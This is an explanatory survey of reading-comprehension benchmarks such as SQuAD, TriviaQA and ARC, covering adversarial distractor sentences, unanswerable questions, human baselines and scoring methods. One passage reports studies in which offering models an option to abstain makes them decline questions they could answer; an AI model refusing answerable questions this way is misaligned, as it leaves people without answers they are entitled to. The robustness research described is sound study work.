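The failure of a partial-input baseline proves even less. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made a version of SNLI with a code letter in each sentence. For example, if the first sentence has an A, then a B in the second means that it follows from the first, an F means that it contradicts the first, and a D means that it does neither. If the first sentence has a C, the same three letters have different meanings. Each letter occurs equally often with every label, so a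 model that sees only one sentence can do no better than guess, while a model that sees both can get a perfect score from the letters alone.

They also found a less artificial case in the original SNLI data. BERT scored 70.1% with only the second sentence and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the first. With that noun, it solved 15% of the pairs it had previously got wrong. For example, given "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera", it correctly chose contradiction, apparently because people near a camera in the training captions were usually smiling. Some of the gain may be legitimate, since a single noun can be real evidence, but "camera" alone doesn't show whether a boy is crying.

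The result also depends on whether the model is only prompted with the partial input or trained on it. Models that receive only the endings in a prompt do worse on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, than on the original. But *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained on the endings alone did better on GoldenSwag, reaching 93% compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

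Feng and colleagues say this caution applies to Kaushik and Lipton's favourable verdict on SQuAD. The shortcut that Weissenborn and colleagues described, picking a phrase of the right type near the question's words, requires both the question and the passage. Hiding either one prevents a system from using the shortcut as well as from reading properly, so QANet's scores of 4.0% and 14.8% cannot show whether it used the shortcut on the full test. A more direct test is to keep both the question and the passage, and add a sentence that contains the question's words but gives a wrong answer.

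## What happened when misleading sentences and unanswerable questions were added?

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added misleading sentences to SQuAD passages. One passage says that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. BiDAF answered correctly at first. The researchers then added a sentence to the end of the passage saying that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and BiDAF answered "Jeff Dean".

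### How to write a distracting sentence

A distracting sentence has to resemble the question without answering it, since otherwise the correct answer would change. Jia and Liang produced most of the wording by program. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their main method works like this:

1. Change the meaning of the question. Replace nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
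2. Find the type of the real answer and take the false answer that goes with it from a list covering 26 types. Here that is "Central Park".
3. Use about 50 grammar rules to combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five online workers correct the sentence independently, then have three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the real answer.

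This leaves up to five versions of the misleading sentence. The program tests the system on each one and counts only the worst result. In a milder form of the test, it adds one version at random without first trying any on the system. The sentence always goes at the end of the passage, because inserting it in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

Researchers already knew they could make image-recognition programs misidentify a picture by adding noise too faint for a person to see. Such programs are too sensitive, because they react to a change that makes no difference. Jia and Liang were looking for the opposite fault, which they called overstability. An overstable model treats "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as the same, even though the two words that differ make them describe different events.

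### Sixteen models and some people

They tested 16 published models on 1,000 questions from the development set. The table gives F1 scores for three of the models, the average for all 16, and the scores of online workers.

| Reader | Original passage | Worst of up to five sentences | One random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50.4% | 23.2% | 30.4% |
| BiDAF | 75.5% | 34.3% | 45.7% |
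| Mnemonic Reader, the least affected network | 78.5% | 46.6% | 56.0% |
| Average of 16 models | 75.4% | 36.4% | 46.6% |
| People | 92.6% | 79.5% | 89.2% |

The 13-point drop for people exaggerates how much the sentences confused them. A different group of three workers answered each version of a passage, and the test counted only the worst score from up to five groups. People make occasional mistakes even on unchanged passages. If each group made a mistake on 5% of questions, at least one of five groups would make a mistake on 23% of them. Jia and Liang therefore consider the last column a fairer measure. In that column, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost an average of 29.

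Models and people also made different kinds of errors. When one of the four models Jia and Liang studied most closely switched to a wrong answer, that answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang checked 100 of BiDAF's failures and found only one in which the added sentence could pass for an answer to the question.

The rule of thumb described by Weissenborn and colleagues would predict this, since the added sentence contains a phrase of a suitable type among the question's words. The models still answered many questions correctly despite the added sentences, but often in cases where matching words would also have given the right answer. Of the questions BiDAF still answered correctly, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. The models were also misled less often on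 short questions, because changing one word of a short question produces a sentence that bears little resemblance to it.

In another experiment, the added text didn't have to make sense. A program searched for any ten words that would mislead a model, trying common words and words from the question. The average score of four models fell from 75.7% to 6.7%. But these strings were much less effective against models they weren't chosen for. Those that reduced a single BiDAF network to 4.8% left a combination of BiDAF networks at 46.4%, whereas the grammatical sentences worked almost as well on other models.

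### Training on the distracting sentences

An obvious remedy is to put distracting sentences in the training data. Jia and Liang did this with BiDAF, using the program's sentences without the workers' corrections:

| Test passages | Ordinary training | Training with distracting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8% | 75.1% |
| Worst distracting sentence, at the end | 34.8% | 70.4% |
| Same method, but at the beginning and with other false answers | 34.3% | 39.2% |

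The third row shows that BiDAF had learned very little about telling a correct answer from a similar wrong one, despite the improvement in the second row. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid "Jeff Dean" and the other false answers on the list.

### Questions that the passage does not answer

Jia and Liang then worked with Rajpurkar on SQuAD 2.0. They thought one cause of the weakness was that every SQuAD question had an answer in its passage, so systems never had to check whether the passage supported the phrase they chose.

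One SQuAD passage lists several conservation measures, including a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A system that has to answer every question may well return "Bald Eagle Protection Act" when asked for the name of the 1937 treaty. The passage never names the treaty, so the system should abstain.

Rajpurkar and colleagues showed online workers whole SQuAD articles and asked them to write up to five unanswerable questions per paragraph. Each question had to mention things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer, which the worker highlighted. Workers also saw the existing questions, which encouraged them to write similar ones. They had about seven minutes per paragraph and were paid $10.50 an hour. This produced 53,775 new questions, which make up a third of the training set and about half of the development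 and test sets.

The researchers read 100 of them and sorted them by what made them impossible:

| Reason | Share | Passage | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another name, number or date | 21% | Gives a projection from a Third Assessment Report | Asks for the fourth report's projection |
| A word with the opposite meaning | 20% | The dinosaurs' extinction let rainforests spread | Which extinction made rainforests decline? |
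| A condition that rules out the stated answer | 15% | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers | What did it give away unconditionally? |
| A negation added or removed | 9% | Pharmacies outsource risky preparations | What have they never outsourced? |
| A condition that nothing meets | 4% | An army left a city, then returned and held it | After which battle did it leave for good? |
| Other missing information | 24% | A bacterium caused the Black Death | Who discovered the bacterium? |

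The other 7% were answerable after all.

A system gets full marks for abstaining on an unanswerable question and nothing for answering it. The models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested estimated the probability that a question had no answer, and abstained when it passed a threshold chosen on the development set. The best model, an improved version of Clark and Gardner's network, scored 85.8% F1 on the original SQuAD but 66.3% on SQuAD 2.0. People scored 89.5% on SQuAD 2.0, and abstaining every time would earn 48.9%. About half of the model's wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the phrases that the workers had highlighted as plausible.

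These models did badly even though, unlike BiDAF in the earlier experiment, they had trained on the same kind of questions. This was partly because people had written the unanswerable questions. When a program made questions unanswerable by swapping in different names, numbers and opposites, the same network scored 89.6% on that development set, compared with 67.6% on SQuAD 2.0's.

### A quick recovery, and some clues

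Models improved quickly. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) describes a BERT-based model that reached 83% in 2019. The best models had passed the human baseline by the time Sen and Saffari (2020) examined the dataset in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, less than two years after its release.

Sen and Saffari also found that workers often made a question impossible to answer by adding a negation. Of the questions containing "n't", 85% had no answer, as did 89% of those containing "never". Because of this annotation artefact, a model could learn to abstain whenever a question contained one of these words. However, negation accounted for only 9% of the sample that Rajpurkar and colleagues read, so it could not explain high scores on the whole test.

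*Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) measured how much a question's wording revealed overall about whether it had an answer. BERT, trained to predict this from the question alone, was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% for always giving the same response. A model that was also given the passage was right 94.1% of the time. The wording therefore contained some clues, but the workers had mostly succeeded in making impossible questions look like ordinary ones.

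Sen and Saffari's BERT scored 75.6% on SQuAD 2.0 and still scored 49.5% when they removed the questions. The second score is less bad than it looks, because half of the development questions are unanswerable and a model that always abstained would score 50.1%. A more telling finding is that models were better at answering questions that shared many words with the passage, but worse at noticing when such questions had no answer. This is a milder form of the overstability that Jia and Liang described.

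Unanswerable questions are harder to recognise when they come from real searches. For each Google search in Natural Questions, an annotator looked for the answer in a Wikipedia article. One person asked which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, when none did. A strong model correctly judged whether there was an answer for 82.5% of questions in Natural Questions, compared with 94.1% in SQuAD 2.0. Pairs of annotators agreed only 78.9% of the time, so some of the gap comes from unclear cases. The Wikipedia articles also average 131 paragraphs, while a SQuAD 2.0 question comes with one.

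### Keeping only the questions that beat a model

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used SQuAD's format to try out the live screening that Richardson and colleagues had proposed for MCTest. A worker read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer, and then a model answered the question. If the model's answer overlapped with the worker's by more than 40% F1, the model was counted as correct and the worker tried again. Workers saw the model's answers and could look for its weaknesses, whereas ARC's filters sorted existing questions.

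The researchers collected 12,000 questions written to beat each of three models: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Workers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of their attempts and RoBERTa on 44.0%. The project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents a question. For 57 of 100 sampled SQuAD questions, the passage stated the answer in almost the same words as the question. This was true of only 8 of 100 questions written to beat BiDAF. Compared with the SQuAD sample, more of these questions required paraphrase, outside knowledge or combining several facts.

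Such questions are clearly harder, but not all of the difficulty comes from reading. BERT scored zero EM by design, because the questions were chosen from those it had answered incorrectly. When Bartolo and colleagues trained new copies of BERT on the same data, changing only the random settings, the copies scored 18.9% on average. The original model had missed the questions they answered correctly because of accidents in its training run. Phang and colleagues found that this dataset, like the filtered ones, lowered scores generally but lowered them most for the model used to build it.

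The questions also became harder for people. A question may defeat a strong model because it requires careful reading, or just because it is unclear. Three other workers tried to answer each test question, and for 17% of the questions that had beaten RoBERTa, none of them could match the writer's answer. The researchers dropped these questions. On the rest, people scored 73.7% F1, compared with 78.5% on the questions written against BiDAF.

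*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) made this kind of collection continuous. On its website, people try to fool current models, other people check the results, and better models take over in each new round. The share of attempts that succeed also measures how easily the model is fooled. In the first two rounds of question answering, 33.74% of 36,406 examples fooled the model.

Kiela and colleagues also discuss the objections that questions written to fool a model may be unnatural, and that writers may concentrate on one weakness while later models lose the ability to handle earlier ones. They recommend using several different models at once and testing on every past round as well as on ordinary questions. Scores from different rounds are still hard to compare. The method is also expensive, with examples for *Adversarial NLI* costing about a dollar each, compared with 50 cents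 for SNLI. The extra cost would be worthwhile if the tests lasted longer. Bowman and Dahl object to such tests for the same reasons they object to filtered ones.

### Does training on such questions help?

Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each source and tested it on all of them. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training questions | SQuAD test | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
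|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8% | 53.8% | 34.0% | 22.1% |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0% | 64.3% | 51.5% | 39.9% |
| Written against BERT | 75.1% | 60.7% | 49.8% | 38.8% |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1% | 57.1% | 49.5% | 41.0% |

Training RoBERTa on questions written to beat BiDAF, by then an old model, improved its score on questions written to beat RoBERTa almost as much as training on questions of that second kind. It lowered RoBERTa's SQuAD score by less than three points. The drop was larger when the question writers had tried to beat a stronger model, but it disappeared when the new questions were mixed with the full SQuAD training set. RoBERTa scored 86.3% on SQuAD and 26.7% in the last column after training on SQuAD alone, and 86.9% and 52.7% after training on SQuAD and all three new sets.

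In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a stricter comparison. They gave workers the same passages and randomly assigned them to write ordinary questions, questions to fool BERT, or questions to fool ELECTRA, another language model. Training on questions that had fooled a model usually helped on the test sets of Bartolo and colleagues but usually hurt elsewhere. On 9 of 12 other datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions. RoBERTa's EM was 66.4% on SQuAD and 47.0% on TriviaQA after training on ordinary questions, compared with 60.0% and 37.0% after training on the questions that had fooled BERT.

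One reason is that the writers learned what the model was good at and avoided it. The development set of ordinary questions contained 148 that began with "when", but the equally large set of questions that had fooled BERT contained only 50. A model trained on the second set therefore sees few questions about dates. Training on a random selection of the same writers' questions, including those that had failed to fool BERT, lowered scores less. RoBERTa then scored 65.4% on SQuAD and 43.3% on TriviaQA.

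The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since both found that questions written to fool a strong model are a poor substitute for ordinary ones, and Bartolo and colleagues got their best results using both. One round of collection may also not be enough. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds and retrained the model after each. Workers wrote sentences that either followed from a given paragraph or did not. Training on ordinary sentences worked better for the first four rounds, but by the end, training on sentences written to fool the model led to 26% fewer errors on a separate test written by experts. All the sentences were about just ten paragraphs, and it is unclear whether questions about thousands of paragraphs would give the same result.

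### Current models and unhelpful text

Applications now often run a search and give a language model the results along with the user's question. Some of that text is bound to be useless, so the weakness Jia and Liang found has become a practical problem.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, includes a direct test in which the model answers factual questions twice, once with no documents and once with related documents that do not contain the answer. After training on long texts, the model scored 30–40% lower with the documents, in relative terms. At that rate, a model that answered 60% of the questions correctly without documents would drop to about 40% with them. Further training on questions with irrelevant text reduced the loss to 10%. Given Jia and Liang's results with BiDAF, that improvement may not carry over to other kinds of distraction.

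Irrelevant text can lower accuracy even when the answer is present. In *NanoKnow* (2026), researchers gave a small model called nanochat a document containing the answer, then added the highest-ranked search result that lacked it. Accuracy fell, and it was lowest when the document with the answer was placed between two without it. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment that added irrelevant text to SQuAD passages and a set of multi-step questions. The effect on models' performance varied by task.

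Larger models may also be affected. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that language models, including those trained to reason step by step, "easily lose their way in noisy contexts". The loss of 30–40% was measured on only one model, so it does not show how large the effect is in the strongest models of late 2026.

Average scores can also conceal the effect of irrelevant text. If it changes ten of 100 answers from right to wrong and another ten from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although a fifth of the answers have changed. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that steady averages hide such reversals. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026), which tests models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on facts about companies, therefore uses a "distraction rate". This is the share of a model's correct answers without any text that become wrong once irrelevant text is added.

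*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models also fail on unanswerable questions, responding as if an answer existed. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that merely offering an option to abstain can make a model decline questions it is able to answer, though larger models did this less. Declining too often would raise a model's score on a test made up only of unanswerable questions, but lower it on SQuAD 2.0, where about half of the test questions have answers.

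## Did machines read better than people, and was the comparison fair?

In January 2018, Alibaba and Microsoft announced that their systems had matched or beaten people on SQuAD. A few months earlier, Jia and Liang had shown that adding one sentence to a passage could mislead similar systems but had little effect on people. Knowing where SQuAD's human score came from makes the two results easier to reconcile.

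### Where the human scores came from

| Dataset | Human score | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| MCTest (MC500) | 96.9% | Paid raters, leaving out those who got less than 80% right |
| SQuAD 1.0 | 77.0% EM, 86.8% F1 | Paid workers, each compared with other workers |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 82.3% EM, 91.2% F1 | Paid workers |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 79.7% | One annotator, who abstained if the documents lacked evidence |
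| TriviaQA, web | 75.4% | One annotator, under the same rule |
| ARC | None reported | – |

The MCTest figure is the closest to an ordinary exam result. Richardson and colleagues averaged the scores of ten raters per story after dropping the 4.1% who scored below 80%. One of those dropped got 29% of 1,056 questions right, not much better than guessing, and another got 75% of 336. Together the two got about 40% right, so keeping raters like them would have lowered the average by two or three points. The rule sensibly excludes people who click at random, but it also excludes people who try hard and read badly. Most of the raters answered everything correctly. The best system listed on *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)* scored 71.00%, so the exact human figure hardly mattered until pretrained models came close to it.

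No single person took the whole SQuAD test. Each question had at least three answers, and Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second as the human attempt and the others as the key, so the human score measures how often one worker agrees with another. In version 1.0, it was 77.0% EM on the test set and 80.3% on the development set, and most of the mismatches were over inessential words, as in the monsoon example. The test score rose to 82.3% in version 1.1, though people's reading ability had presumably not improved.

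The workers had little reason to do their best. At the suggested speed, they had 24 seconds for each question and earned six cents for it. When a group of researchers later answered SQuAD questions, they did significantly better than the workers and about as well as the best systems of 2019. The researchers also did much better than those systems on new questions about newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews.

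TriviaQA's human score depends mainly on how often the documents contained the evidence, because Joshi and colleagues had their annotator abstain when it was missing, and each abstention lowered the score. Systems had no reason to abstain, so one could get full marks for copying *The Guns of Navarone* from a text that doesn't mention the Dodecanese Campaign, where the annotator would have had to leave the answer blank.

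This also makes the gap between people and machines hard to measure. On the web part, Clark and Gardner's final system scored nine points below the human score. The verified subset contains only questions that the annotator got right, so the human score there is 100% by definition and the gap is 20 points.

Clark and colleagues report no human score for ARC, even though its questions come from exams written for pupils. Their paper therefore doesn't show whether a system that scores 90% does better or worse than an eighth-grader.

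### Agreeing with people better than they agree with each other

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told the Associated Press he doubted that any system could do better than people on SQuAD, because "people are defining what's correct" (Matt O'Brien, 2018, *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines*).

This seems right as a point about understanding, but a system can still score higher than a person for two reasons unrelated to reading. The system's answer counts as correct if it matches any of the three workers' answers, while the person's answer has only two others to match. A system can also learn which form of an answer workers usually choose and give that form every time.

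Suppose that 70% of workers would answer "monsoon trough" to a question and the other 30% would answer "movement of the monsoon trough". With three independent answers per question, the expected EM scores are:

a worker, compared with two others: 0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.79

a system that varies its answers as workers do, compared with three: 0.7 × (1 − 0.3³) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7³) = 0.88

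a system that always gives the shorter answer: 1 − 0.3³ = 0.97

All three understood the passage equally well, yet their scores differ by up to 18 points. Most SQuAD questions leave less room for disagreement, so the effect on the overall score must be much smaller. But the systems that beat the human score in January 2018 did so by only a few tenths of a point.

Some questions were vague. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact gives an example in *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018). When asked for the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building". People were marked wrong on this question if "Edinburgh" happened to be the second answer on the list, and right otherwise.

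While building NewsQA, Trischler and colleagues tested how much the human score depends on how it is measured. They had four English speakers answer 1,000 SQuAD development questions and compared their answers with those of SQuAD's second group of workers. The four scored 65.0% EM and 80.7% F1, compared with the official 80.3% and 90.5%. The best single network published at the time had an F1 of 77.8%, about 13 points below the official human score but only about three below the new one. Trischler and colleagues' own network did better than the four people on SQuAD questions that they had classed as ambiguous or lacking information. This was probably because the network had learned in training how SQuAD's workers tended to answer, and the four people had not.

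### The announcements of January 2018

Crowdworkers scored 82.304% exact match (EM) on SQuAD 1.1, while Microsoft's system scored 82.650% and Alibaba's scored 82.440%. The test set has roughly 10,000 questions, so the systems led by about 35 and 14 questions. The 95% margin for a single score on a test of that size is about 0.75 points either way. Both leads are well within that margin, so it isn't clear that the systems were better than the workers even on SQuAD.

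The systems had also outscored people only on exact match, and none had passed the human F1 score of 91.2%. A system with more exact matches than people but a lower F1 must be further from the reference answers when it misses. People missed mostly by including extra words, while more of the systems' misses were wrong answers.

O'Brien describes an error by Microsoft's system. Asked which Carolina Panthers player made the most interceptions in the 2015 season, the system answered Josh Norman, who had four, instead of Kurt Coleman, who had seven. Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft's research division said the question needed "some very simple reasoning" that the machine could not do.

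Alibaba made a stronger claim than Microsoft. Luo Si, its chief scientist for language processing, called the result "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension" in *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on the company's news site, Alizila. Microsoft announced an AI that answers questions about a document "as well as a human", and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, added that computers were still a long way from comprehending general text as people do.

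Journalists described the results less carefully. In 2018, Fortune ran a Bloomberg story under the headline *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do*. According to Full Fact, CNN reported that computers were "getting better than humans at reading", and The Next Web, a technology news site, attributed a similar line to Newsweek. The Bloomberg story also described the test as a quiz of more than 100,000 questions. That is the size of the whole dataset, and the systems had already been trained on about 80% of it, including the answers.

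Researchers objected almost at once. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI claims, wrote on 15 January that SQuAD showed only that machines could highlight relevant passages. Others commented in an article that ran in Valley News. Oren Etzioni, then head of AI2, where ARC was being developed, called the result a large step for the companies' marketing "but a small step for humankind", because small changes to a paragraph could make the systems behave very badly. Stephen Merity, a researcher at Salesforce, found it an "amazing achievement" but thought it was "madness" to call it superhuman. He pointed out that the systems always returned something and could not signal when a paragraph had too little information. Ernest Davis of New York University said that readers draw on a great deal of knowledge about the world, and that extracting meaning in that richer sense was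 still an unsolved problem.

Two results supported Etzioni's and Merity's objections. Jia and Liang had already measured the brittleness, and when SQuAD 2.0 added unanswerable questions later that year, the best model tested in its paper scored 23 points below people.

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of SQuAD's creators, was cautious too, saying there remained "actually quite a big jump" before machines could truly read and understand. Percy Liang, another of its creators, said even elementary school reading exercises were harder, since they often ask why someone did something or what would have happened otherwise. Full Fact also quotes Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, who said the human evaluation was meant to assess the quality of the dataset, not people's abilities.

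Goldberg is right about what the number measures, but Rajpurkar and colleagues had made the comparison before the companies did. Their abstract gave the human score next to their own model's, as a sign that the dataset was a good challenge. In January 2018, Rajpurkar said that the goal had always been to reach human-level performance. Publishing a figure as "human performance" made it likely that someone would announce that a machine had passed it.

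Five years later, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined such claims about SQuAD and SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests on which systems had also passed the human baseline, in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*. They argued that serious limitations in both benchmarks made comparisons between people and models unreliable, and called for fairer and more transparent benchmarks.

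### One option at a time

Even without a human score, ARC shows how much a comparison with people depends on giving everyone the same test. Researchers put multiple-choice questions to language models in two ways. In the first, the model sees the question without the list of options. A program then measures how probable the model finds each option as a continuation, corrects for length, and picks the option with the highest score:

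score(option) = log p(option | question) / length of option

In the second, the model sees the question and all the options together and chooses a letter, as a pupil would.

The first method suits models that have learned only to continue text, and nobody has to extract an answer from a long response. But it can make some questions almost impossible, because the model judges each option without seeing the others. In *In Case You Missed It*, Borchmann (2024) gives the example of a question that asks which option most likely has the greatest mass. "Puppy" is right if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but wrong if they include a horse.

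Borchmann found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 64% on ARC's Challenge Set when given the answer options separately and 93% when given them together. His table lists 64.2% and 91.3% for the earlier Llama 3 70B, so the text may name the wrong version, but the gain is at least 27 points either way. The gap between scores on the Challenge and Easy Sets also shrank, by a factor of up to six. The Challenge Set had looked hard for current models partly because of how researchers gave the test.

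He estimates that 31% of Challenge questions and 21% of Easy ones are hard to answer without seeing the alternatives. He got these figures by having GPT-4o sort the questions after reading a few examples. One of the examples is contradictory, because it labels a question about hot rock as unanswerable without the other options but then explains that each option is easy to check by itself. Human judgements of the Challenge Set still suggest that the estimate is reasonable. In the study by Boratko and colleagues, annotators used the label "question logic" for questions that make no sense without their options. A majority of annotators chose it for 17% of questions, and at least one annotator chose it for 41%.

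These questions cannot explain the whole gain. If Llama did no better than chance on them when it scored options separately, it would get 25% right. Raising that to 93% would add 0.31 × 68, or about 21 points, but the actual gain was 29. On some of the remaining questions, the probability of an option's wording must therefore have been a poor measure of whether the model could answer correctly.

Developers seldom say which method they used. Borchmann tested their models both ways and checked which result was closer to the published score:

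| Model | Published score | Options separately | Options together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4% | 57.4% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.9% | 64.2% | 91.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.7% | 59.9% | 83.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3% | 70.7% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek 67B | 59.0% | 60.1% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V2 | 92.4% | 70.3% | 92.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.5% | 54.1% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.4% | 47.3% | 86.6% |

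His table lists DeepSeek 67B's published score as coming from showing the options together. This is almost certainly a slip, since the score, 59.0%, is one point from the result for separate options and more than 25 points from the result for options shown together. With that row corrected, the first six rows show that in three model families, the older model's score comes from presenting each option separately and the newer model's from presenting them together.

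Readers who compared the published scores would have greatly overestimated the progress. The published score rose by 35.5 points from Llama 2 to Llama 3, but would have risen by only 11.7 if the options had been shown together both times. Between the two DeepSeek models, the published rise was 33.4 points, compared with 7.6 with the same method for both. The choice of method can also reverse a ranking. Qwen 14B scores seven points lower than Mistral 7B when the options are shown separately, but 12 points higher when they are shown together.

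OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, does have a human score, 92%. Borchmann found that Llama 3.1 70B scored 48% when given each answer option separately, apparently far below people, but 89% when given all the options together. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 96% with the options together, above the human score. People had seen all the options, so only the second method gives the models the same test.

A model that sees the options may favour the one listed first, as Borchmann acknowledges, or use patterns among the options. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone, without seeing the questions. But pupils also rule out silly answers, so a test that prevents only the machine from doing so isn't a fair comparison either. Showing the options is clearly better for comparing models with people, though a high score doesn't prove that the model could have produced the answer unaided.

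### Right answers marked wrong

SQuAD and TriviaQA don't offer answer options, but their scoring can put anyone who hasn't learned how the answer key words its answers at a disadvantage. Trischler and colleagues give the example of "1996" and "in 1996", which are equally correct, but if the key contains only one, the other scores 0 on EM. (The paper puts the F1 at 0.5, though the usual formula gives 0.67.) Trischler and colleagues concluded that such simple measures were inadequate for judging complex answers.

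Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) studied such errors systematically in *Tomayto, Tomahto*. They collected more than 23,000 human judgements of answers that several systems had given to SQuAD questions. Raters accepted an answer if it was equivalent to the key or better. The researchers found that F1 gives a false impression of gradual differences between answers that are simply right or wrong. They then trained a version of BERT to make the same judgement, and its results were significantly closer to the raters' judgements than F1 scores were.

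The problem became worse when models began to answer in their own words. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) checked answers by hand on a version of Natural Questions without documents. In more than half of the cases where string matching failed, the answer meant the same as the key. When people did the grading, the score of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that had seen no examples of the task, rose by nearly 60% in relative terms, which brought it level with the best existing systems. String matching had lowered every system's score, but it had lowered InstructGPT's so much that it distorted the comparison between them.

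Using a language model as the grader fixes much of this. But Kamalloo and colleagues also found that automatic graders had trouble detecting invented details in long answers, which made language models look better than they were. The grader in *ListQA* disagreed with people on 7% of answers. Unless its errors cancel out, a grader with that rate of disagreement cannot determine who was ahead in a contest like the one in January 2018, where the leads were 0.1 and 0.3 points.

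Regrading only the machine's answers would make the comparison unfair in a new way. Joshi and colleagues examined 100 of BiDAF's errors on TriviaQA and found that six were valid answers or had a wrong answer key, and another twelve were partly right. BiDAF missed about 60% of the questions, so crediting the six would raise its score from 40% to about 44%, and fully crediting all eighteen would raise it to about 51%. But Joshi and colleagues had marked their human annotator against the same key, so some of the annotator's "mistakes" were probably correct. On SQuAD, people lost most of their points over inessential words, so a grader that ignored such differences would also raise the human score, possibly by more than the systems' scores.

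## How did the scores reach their ceiling, and what are the tests used for now?

In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had answered 96.3% of ARC's Challenge questions correctly. Five years earlier, none of the programs that Clark and colleagues tried had done significantly better than guessing on these questions. Scores on the other three datasets climbed similarly, and the developers of the strongest models have since largely stopped reporting them.

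### From the first baselines to the latest scores

| Test and measure | Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest (MC500), accuracy | 2013 | Word matching with BIUTEE | 63.3% |
| | 2016 | Network of Trischler and colleagues | 71.0% |
| | 2018 | GPT, with reading strategies | 78.7% |
| | 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training | 95.3% |
| SQuAD, F1 | 2016 | Logistic regression | 51.0% |
| | 2016 | BiDAF, 12 copies | 81.1% |
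| | 2018 | BERT, several copies | 93.2% |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 2018 | Improved network of Clark and Gardner | 66.3% |
| SQuAD 2.0, EM | 2026 | Llama 3 8B, trained on SQuAD | 90.9% |
| TriviaQA with documents, EM | 2017 | BiDAF | 40.3% |
| | 2017 | Final system of Clark and Gardner | 66.4% |
| TriviaQA, closed-book, EM | 2020 | GPT-3 | 71.2% |
| | 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 91.8% |
| ARC, Challenge, accuracy | 2018 | DGEM | 27.1% |
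| | 2019 | Aristo | about 64% |
| | January 2021 | Top of the public ranking | 81.1% |
| | 2023 | GPT-4 | 96.3% |
| | 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 96.9% |

Only the MCTest rows cover the same task throughout. SQuAD added unanswerable questions, and models began answering TriviaQA questions without the documents. On ARC, developers began showing models all the options together, which raised one Llama model's score by at least 27 points.

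In October 2018, BERT beat the human scores on SQuAD much more clearly than the results that had made headlines that January. Several copies of the model, also trained on TriviaQA, together scored 87.4% EM and 93.2% F1, compared with human scores of 82.3% and 91.2%. The objections to the human scores still applied, but chance could no longer explain the lead.

AI2's Aristo, a system built for science exams, also improved sharply in 2019. It combined several programs, including retrieval and PMI solvers like those used to filter ARC, with language models based on BERT and RoBERTa. It scored over 90% on the New York Regents exam for eighth-graders and over 83% on the one for twelfth-graders, counting only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. The best entry in the 2016 Kaggle competition had scored 59.3% on eighth-grade questions. Most of the recent gain came from the language models.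 Aristo scored only about 64% on ARC's Challenge Set.

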